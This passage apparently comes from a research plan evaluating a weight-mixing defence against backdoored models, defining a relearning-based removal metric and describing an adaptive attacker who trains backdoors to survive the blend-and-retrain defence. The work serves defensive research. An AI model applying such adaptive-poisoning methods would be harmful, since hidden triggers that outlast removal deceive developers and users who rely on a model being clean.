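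E = relearned ASR of the model − relearned ASR of the never-poisoned model

If E is 90 points for plain retraining and 85 for the mixed model, mixing has achieved almost nothing, even if both had an ASR of 1% before relearning. If E is near zero for the mixed model, the backdoor is gone as far as this test can detect. A clearly positive E for the full reset would mean that the teacher or the retraining data had reintroduced the backdoor. The experiment needs several draws of N as well as several poisoned models, since one lucky draw could break a backdoor that most draws would leave working.

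Besides backdoors that survive plain retraining, the test should include at least one from an attacker who knows about the blend. Such an attacker can simulate the defence while poisoning the model, by minimising

L_clean(θ) + L_bd(θ) + average over N of L_bd(R((1−α)θ + αβN))

where R stands for a short run of clean retraining. The last term rewards weights whose backdoor still works after a typical blend and repair. This is the approach of Dormant Backdoor with a reset added to the simulation. It would be expensive for a large language model but quite feasible for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers should then try values of α that the attacker did not prepare for, because a defender can keep α secret as easily as N.
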